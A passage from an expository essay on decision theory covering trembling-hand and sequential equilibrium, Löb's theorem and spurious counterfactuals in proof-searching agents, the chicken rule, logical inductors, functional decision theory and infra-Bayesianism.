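
q = [f + (1 − f)s²] / [f + (1 − f)s].

If s is 1 per cent and f is 0.1 per cent, q is about 10 per cent, so player 2 stops and backward induction gives the right answer. When errors are rare, player 2 stops whenever slips are more than about twice as common as people who always continue. As with the lone agent whose mistakes might come from cosmic rays, the result depends on whether one error is a sign of another, and how rare the errors are makes little difference.

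### Trembling-hand and sequential equilibrium

Game theorists often settle this question by definition. The test for Selten's 1975 trembling-hand equilibrium replaces the equilibrium strategies with nearby ones in which small mistakes, or trembles, give every possible move a positive probability. The equilibrium passes if some sequence of these nearby strategies approaches the original ones and each player's original strategy is a best response at every step. The ratio formula then works at each step.

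For games played in stages, Selten made the trembles at different decision points independent, even when the same person moves at both. Suppose that player 1 trembles with probability e₁ at the first move and e₃ at the third. Then

q = e₁e₃ / e₁ = e₃,

which approaches zero. Player 2 should therefore stop, and only the backward-induction equilibrium survives. The first tremble cancels out, so it tells him nothing about the next one.

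Trembles can also affect whole plans instead of single moves. Player 1 has three plans: to stop at once, to continue and then stop, and to continue twice. Suppose she adopts the second by mistake with probability 2e and the third with probability e. Then

q = e / (2e + e) = 1/3

at every step of the sequence. Player 2 is now willing to continue with probability 1/3, player 1 is willing to stop, and Binmore's equilibrium survives. In both cases the players approach perfection, and every mistake becomes as rare as one likes. The answers differ because someone who mistakenly adopts a plan to continue twice will probably not correct herself halfway through.

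In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed sequential equilibrium, which specifies the players' beliefs as well as their strategies. At every decision point, including those that play never reaches, the player assigns probabilities to what has happened so far. The player's strategy from there on must be optimal given those beliefs and the other players' strategies. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning they are the limit of beliefs calculated by the ratio formula from strategies that give every move a positive probability.

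In the centipede game, player 2 can see exactly what has happened, so consistency adds nothing. Sequential equilibrium gives the backward-induction answer because he expects player 1 to follow her equilibrium strategy at the third move, however she got there. Beliefs matter more when moves are hidden. Suppose that player 1 can stop, go left or go right, and that player 2 sees only whether she stopped. If she is certain to stop, the probability that she went left, given that she did not stop, is 0/0. Trembles with probability e to the left and e² to the right give a limit of 1 as e approaches 0. Reversing them gives 0, and equal trembles give 1/2. Consistency allows all three beliefs, so here it supplies a conditional probability but does not determine which one is right.

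With two players, consistency can be much stricter. Suppose that everyone expects players 1 and 2 to choose A, and that player 3 learns only that at least one of them chose B. If they tremble independently with probabilities e₁ and e₂, the probability that both chose B is

e₁e₂ / (e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂),

which approaches zero however the two trembles shrink. Player 3 must be certain that exactly one of them made a mistake. This is reasonable if mistakes are slips of the hand. But if both players learned the game from the same badly printed instructions, player 3 might well think that both had chosen B, and no sequential equilibrium allows that belief.

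## Agents that can prove what they will do

A computer program can rule out its own acts more firmly than any player in a game can. If the past and the laws of nature determine an agent's act, the agent can still suppose that the past was different or that a law was broken. But what a deterministic program returns is a mathematical fact, so a program that has proved from its own code that it will take $10 rather than $5 cannot consistently suppose that it takes the $5.

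Demski and Garrabrant write the choice between the notes as two short programs, A for the agent and U for the universe, each of which can refer to the other's code. U returns 10 if A returns 10 and 5 if A returns 5, and this number is the agent's utility. A works as follows:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns 5, then U returns x, and if A returns 10, then U returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
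2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

If A searches for long enough, it always returns 5. This is surprising because U returns 5 when A returns 5 and 10 when A returns 10, so one would expect the search to find no proof with x greater than y.

### How the agent proves that the $10 is worthless

The "if" in these statements is the one used in formal logic, where "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If P is false, the whole statement is true, whatever Q is.

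The proof also needs a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let PA be Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs and proofs. Löb's theorem is that, for any statement P, if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. With □ for "PA proves", this is

□(□P → P) → □P

According to Löb's theorem, PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is a contradiction, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

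Now let P be the statement "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0". The argument has these steps:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. A's search will then find a proof with x greater than y, since P itself has x = 5 and y = 0. So A returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. A does not return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its condition is false.
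5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use nothing except the code of A and U, so PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
8. A finds a proof and returns 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and they call a conditional like "if A returns 10, then U returns 0" a spurious counterfactual. Every step of the proof is valid. PA also proves "if A returns 10, then U returns 10" directly from U's code, and the two conditionals are compatible because A never returns 10. The mistake is in A's design, which treats a conditional of formal logic as information about what would happen if A took the $10.

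The same circular reasoning can be useful. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) considers programs that read each other's code before they play. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other player will cooperate with it. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let P be "both cooperate". If P is provable, each program finds a proof and cooperates, so P is true. Löb's theorem then implies that P is provable, so both cooperate. *Math for AI safety* adds that two copies of a FairBot with a limited proof search also cooperate if the limit is high enough.

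The same problem arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that Löb's theorem also holds in the usual logics of knowledge and belief once an agent can form statements about its own knowledge. In those logics, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows this. So for every P it knows "if I know P, then P is true", and by Löb's theorem it knows P, even if P is a contradiction. One of these logics is the standard one for the kind of knowledge Aumann assumed in his backward induction theorem. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

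### Which proof the agent finds first

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent treats the notes unequally, since it needs a proof to take the $5 and takes the $10 by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what each note yields and take whichever yields more. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the correct values have very short proofs from U's code. But if we replace U with a more complicated program that always gives the same results, the correct proofs become longer but the spurious ones might not, so the agent may find a spurious proof first.

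*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) works out exactly when an agent of this kind goes wrong. The agent can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether PA proves a given statement. For each note, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one for which PA proves "if I take this note, I get this utility". The order is part of the agent's code, so the agent can reason about what it will record.

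Suppose the agent first checks whether PA proves "if I take the $10, I get 0" for the $10, and "if I take the $5, I get 5" for the $5. If PA proved that the agent does not take the $10, PA would also prove "if I take the $10, I get 0". The agent would then record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and take the $5. So if PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, the agent does not take it. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent does not take the $10, and the agent takes the $5.

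With three possible utilities, there are nine ways to choose which utility to ask about first for each note. If the agent takes the $10 when the recorded values tie, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that it takes the $5 in two of the nine cases. In both, it asks first about 0 for the $10 and about 5 or 10 for the $5.

The problem remains even if the agent is unsure of its situation. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent might be only 95 per cent sure that it is choosing between the two notes, but the spurious proof can still work within that 95 per cent.

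### Taking any act that one can prove one will not take

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy, which Vladimir Slepnev set out in a 2011 post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Before comparing its possible acts, the agent checks whether PA proves that the agent will not perform one of them. If so, it performs that act at once, a step known as playing chicken with the universe, or the chicken rule. Otherwise, it looks for a provable utility for each act and performs the act with the highest utility.

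The rule blocks the spurious proof as follows. Suppose PA proved "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0". PA also proves, from U's code, that if the agent takes the $10, it gets 10, so PA would prove that the agent does not take the $10. But then the rule would make the agent take the $10, and PA would have proved something false, which cannot happen if everything PA proves is true. The agent therefore finds only the correct utilities and takes the $10.

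The agent never has to act on the rule. Its choice is still deterministic, and anyone who trusts PA can work out what it will be. The choice cannot be proved in PA, because the reasoning that predicts it assumes that everything PA proves is true, which PA cannot prove. In Levi's terms, both notes remain serious possibilities for an agent that fully believes only what PA proves.

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. But he argues that something like it is unavoidable for the agents he studies. An agent gets the same protection by first checking, for every act, whether PA proves that the act leads to a utility higher than any the agent could really get. If PA ruled out an act, the agent would record this utility and perform an act that PA had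 ruled out. According to Benson-Tilsen, no other search order guarantees the best result, though his proof assumes no limit on how good an outcome can be.

The obvious version for an agent that uses probabilities is to immediately perform any act that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that this may only raise the act's probability to an infinitesimal in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, developed by Paul Christiano and colleagues. The ratio would then exist but could still have the wrong value, as with other infinitesimal credences.

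Another objection is that the error can return through facts correlated with the act. Suppose an agent always pictures the number on a note just before taking it, and never pictures a number at any other time. We can prove from scans of its brain that it will picture a 5. We can also prove that if it takes the $10, it will picture a 10 and not a 5. If we then suppose that it takes the $10, it both does and does not picture a 5, and from that contradiction we can derive any utility for taking the $10. We did not first have to prove that the agent would not take the $10. The same problem would arise with an accurate predictor in place of the mental picture, if we could prove from the predictor's workings that it predicts the agent will take the $5.

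This objection does not defeat the rule in Slepnev's model, because the facts about the mental picture also entail that the agent does not take the $10. The oracle would report that PA proves this, and the agent would then take the $10. The agent therefore could not have this proof about its mental picture available and still behave as the proof implies. The objection has more force against a real program, which must stop searching at some point. It might find the proof that the $10 is worthless but run out of time before finding the proof that it will not take the $10. The rule also excludes only a certain kind of contradiction, and does not define what would happen if the agent took the other note.

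### False estimates that experience never corrects

An agent that learns from experience instead of searching for proofs can make a similar mistake. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that gets its estimates from a logical inductor, which simulates a market where traders bet on mathematical statements and uses the market prices as probabilities. Traders who bet badly lose their money and, with it, their influence on the prices.

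Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. It bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes the $5 and 0 if it takes the $10. Both bets are conditional, so the market cancels a bet and returns the stake if the agent does not take that note. The trader is rich enough to set the prices, so the agent estimates that the $10 is worth 0 and takes the $5. The trader's bet about the $5 was correct and the market cancels its bet about the $10, so it loses nothing and can make the same bets in the next round. Traders who value the $10 more highly have too little money to change the price, and they cannot gain by being right, because the market cancels their bets on it too.

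A commenter asked whether it would help to add traders who give every act some minimum probability. Another replied that it would not, because the first trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10. Random exploration would make the agent do so, but it has the drawbacks described earlier. Another suggestion was to require the market to respect simple logical consequences and give every proven statement probability 1. This solves the problem of the notes, because it is easy to prove what each is worth. But logical inductors are meant for choices whose consequences the agent cannot prove in the time available.

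Demski and Garrabrant observe that people also have strange beliefs about acts they are sure not to perform. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. This belief is harmless because it makes the worse option look bad. But a formal agent can take the $5 while holding equally strange beliefs about the $10.

### Replacing the agent

The simplest reply is to treat the act as an intervention. We replace A with a program that does nothing except return 10 and work out what U returns, which is 10. If the replacement always returns 5, U returns 5. We never have to suppose that A returns something it does not. Löb's theorem causes no trouble either, because the proofs are about the replacement programs and not about A's search.

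Benson-Tilsen agrees that this method gives the right values whenever the result depends only on what the agent does. Demski and Garrabrant reply that it requires an outsider's view. Before a different agent can be put into the problem, someone must already have divided the world into the agent and everything else, and Demski and Garrabrant think most of the difficulty is in making that division.

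How one makes the division matters when the world contains a predictor or a copy of the agent. In Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem, U runs A twice, once to make the prediction and once to see which boxes the agent takes. The values of the two acts depend on which of these runs we replace:

| What we replace | Take the opaque box alone | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the choice, when the prediction is one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
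| Only the choice, when the prediction is both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |
| The prediction and the choice | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

A causal theorist changes only the agent's choice, which makes taking both boxes better by $1,000. Those who favour taking one box say that both runs use the same program, so the runs cannot give different answers.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other program cooperates. If p stays the same whatever the agent does, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so CDT recommends defecting. Soares and Fallenstein object that this calculation includes outcomes where identical programs do different things, which is impossible.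 The only possible outcomes are that both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each.

Soares and Fallenstein concede that if someone could rewrite one of the programs after the copying, that person should make it defect, as CDT implies. An intervention on one program describes that situation. The dispute is therefore about whether deciding what to do is like rewriting one copy or like choosing what the shared code does. They also point out that, according to CDT, the agent should rewrite its code before the copying so that it will cooperate. A causal theorist can accept this, because rewriting the code at that stage affects what both copies do.

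In another of their cases, a researcher who can predict the agent blackmails it with a computer virus that will cost it $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. He releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, since that saves $50 million. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases the virus. He would not have released it if the agent had been certain to refuse. If his predictions are perfect, no agent ever refuses after the virus is out. If we intervene only on the agent's act, refusing at that point costs $150 million. If we also change the researcher's prediction, refusing costs nothing, because he never releases the virus.

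### Changing the output of every copy

Several authors have tried to define what would follow if the program itself returned a different output wherever it runs. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 with this aim. The "if" clause is then logically impossible, so philosophers call the conditional a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein examine two ways of evaluating counterpossibles in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* and find neither satisfactory.

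One way is to extend Pearl's causal graphs with a node for the program A, with arrows to every event that depends on what A returns. For the two identical programs, arrows run from this node to both players' acts. To evaluate cooperation, we set the node to "cooperate", which makes both players cooperate.

This requires a method for drawing the graph. Someone would have to recognise that two physical machines run the same program, even if one version is in a different programming language or deliberately obscured. Partial copies are harder still, because the graph must represent the other player's copying separately from its randomness. For example, if the other player does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise, cooperating should be worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. There may also be programs that never refer to A but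 still tend to agree with it, for example because they use a rough model of it. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general rule for how a change to one mathematical fact should affect others. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has less control over programs that are less like it, but they ask how this would work.

The other way uses proofs to account for the copies, so nobody has to specify where they are. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, the method checks each act, and it chooses the first act for which PA proves "if A performs this act, this outcome results". In the prisoner's dilemma with an identical program, it finds no proof that either act leads to the outcome worth 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to the outcome worth 2, so it cooperates.

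When a program uses this method to make its own choice, the search order protects it in the same way the chicken rule does. If PA proved that the program would not perform some act, PA would also prove that the act leads to the best outcome. The program would then perform either that act, contradicting the proof, or another act that PA proves leads to the best outcome. Some spurious conditionals may still be provable, but only when the program gets the best outcome anyway.

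The method fails when we use it to evaluate another program. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the acts High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the program we are evaluating always returns Low. PA proves that the program does not return Med, and so also proves "if it returns Med, the outcome is worth 3". If we check Med before High, the method gives Med as the program's best act. Here the spurious conditional makes an untaken act look too good, whereas the earlier one made the $10 look worthless. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a simple program chose High, and compare the program to a rock with "Low" written on it.

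The method also requires a halting oracle, and it does not cover acts with uncertain results because it needs a provable outcome. A version for uncertain cases would presumably calculate expected utility conditional on A's returning a given act, but this condition has probability zero for any act that A does not return. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic we should give up when we suppose that A returns such an act, and how this should affect everything else. They are not sure that these questions have answers.

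Even correct proofs can lead to an uncomfortable result. In a game of Slepnev's, a human and a program each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the program is good at predicting people, so she writes 9. The program proves that she writes 9, so it writes 1 and gets $1, the most it can get given her number.

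### Judging a conditional by the length of its proof

The spurious proof about the $10 seems roundabout, so the difficulty of proving a conditional might show whether it is spurious. A reader of Slepnev's post suggested ignoring "if P, then Q" when the easiest way to prove it is to disprove P or to prove Q on its own. The reply was that one can make any rule of this kind fail by altering the formal system to lengthen chosen proofs.

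Scott Garrabrant made a related conjecture. Roughly, if "if P, then Q" has a much shorter proof than "if P, then not Q", then Q is what would be true if P were true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where this goes wrong. The two programs are:

- U: if A returns 1, return 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. If A returns 2, return 5.
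- A: return 1 if PA proves "if A returns 1, then U returns 10". Otherwise, return 2.

Since PA is consistent, it seems that if A returned 1, U would return 10. But PA proves that if A returns 1, U returns 0:

1. Suppose that A returns 1 and U does not return 0. Then PA is consistent, because U would otherwise have returned 0.
2. A returns 1 only if PA proves "if A returns 1, then U returns 10", so PA does prove this.
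3. PA can check that this proof exists, so it also proves that A returns 1, and therefore that U returns 10.
4. U returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

PA does not prove that U returns 10 if A returns 1. If it did, A would return 1, but PA could also prove from the two conditionals that A does not return 1. A therefore returns 2 and gets 5. On Garrabrant's conjecture, if A had returned 1, it would have got 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent.

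The same thing happens if we limit the length of the proofs that A considers. PA then has a short proof that returning 1 leads to 0. It also proves that returning 1 leads to 10, but every such proof is longer than A's limit, since A would otherwise have found one and returned 1.

The post traces the error to step 2, which reasons from A's act back to the proof search that would have caused it. Causal theorists exclude this kind of backtracking from ordinary counterfactuals. Cutting the arrow from the search to the act would prevent the backtracking, but the post concludes that logic does not yet have a good equivalent of this cut.

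### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) needs such an equivalent. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* as an alternative to both EDT and CDT. They criticise CDT for relying on "impossible interventions", such as changing an agent's choice without changing an accurate prediction of it. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) say that an FDT agent asks which output of its decision function, rather than which physical act, would lead to the best outcome. If a predictor runs the same function, the prediction changes with the choice, so FDT recommends taking only the opaque box and cooperating with an identical program.

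For a deterministic agent, every output except the actual one is logically impossible. On Stalnaker's account, all counterfactuals with impossible conditions are trivially true. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full statement of FDT needs an account on which they are not all trivially true, as well as an account of when two functions are similar. The paper gives no general account of either.

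There is good reason to think that some of these counterfactuals are false. *Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny 2018) gives examples from the theory of computation. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula of logic is valid, or whether an arbitrary program will eventually halt. If an algorithm could decide the first question, an algorithm could also decide the second. But it is false that if an algorithm could decide the first, an algorithm could decide every question in arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein point out that we can reason about how internet security would fail if P equalled NP, meaning roughly that every problem whose solutions are easy to check was also easy to solve. This reasoning would still seem sound if someone proved that P does not equal NP.

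Jenny develops a theory for counterfactuals about computability, and logicians continue to work on the general case, for instance in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). We can judge Jenny's examples because mathematicians already know how the problems in them are related. FDT needs a more specific theory, one that determines how an arbitrary predictor's output would change if the agent's function returned something else. A logic that merely fitted our judgements about familiar cases would not determine what a program should conclude in a new one.

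FDT gives clear advice without a general theory when the relevant copies are obvious, as in the prisoner's dilemma with an identical program. The advice is still controversial. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and explained why he thinks their theory is wrong.

### Giving a contradiction the highest reward

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, avoids counterpossibles by assigning a convenient value to each contradiction. Kosoy explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that it is meant for environments too complex for the agent to describe exactly, including those that can simulate the agent. An infra-Bayesian agent may have a set of probability distributions instead of just one. It finds each act's lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, then chooses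 the act for which this value is highest.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent considers both predictions and does not require them to match its act. If they fail to match, it receives an infinite reward, which Kosoy and Appel call Nirvana:

| | One box predicted | Both boxes predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

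The infinite entries are never the worst case, so they do not affect the choice, and the agent takes only the opaque box. This result depends on using the worst case, because if the agent averaged over the predictions and gave each a positive probability, both acts would have infinite value.

The device also works for the notes. Suppose the agent considers two predictions, that it will take the $5 and that it will take the $10. The worst case for each note is then that the prediction is right, so the $5 is worth 5 and the $10 is worth 10. If the agent considered only the prediction that it will take the $5, taking the $10 would have infinite value, and it would take the $10. Benson-Tilsen's agent behaves the same way when it asks about an enormous utility first.

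One criticism is that the combinations where the prediction is wrong could be crossed out, instead of being given an infinite reward and then ignored. In Newcomb's problem, the result is the same as for an evidential agent that is certain the predictor is right. Infra-Bayesian and evidential agents differ in counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin and, if it lands tails, asks the agent for $100. On heads, the predictor pays the agent a large sum, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An evidential agent that has seen tails refuses, because paying would only lose it $100. An infra-Bayesian agent pays, because it chooses a policy for both results of the toss.

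Defenders of the framework say its main advantage is in learning. Under certain conditions, a sufficiently patient agent will eventually do at least as well as the worst case allowed by any true hypothesis about its environment. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* applies the theory to agents that repeatedly face Newcombian problems, including counterfactual mugging and a version of Newcomb's problem with a slightly unreliable predictor.

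*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports the first working program of this kind. The program keeps a set of imprecise hypotheses, updates them as it learns, and chooses the act with the best worst case. In Newcomb's problem, it found the most profitable strategy and did better than agents based on classical decision theory. So far, it handles only problems with finitely many outcomes where the agent's choices don't change the situations it faces later.
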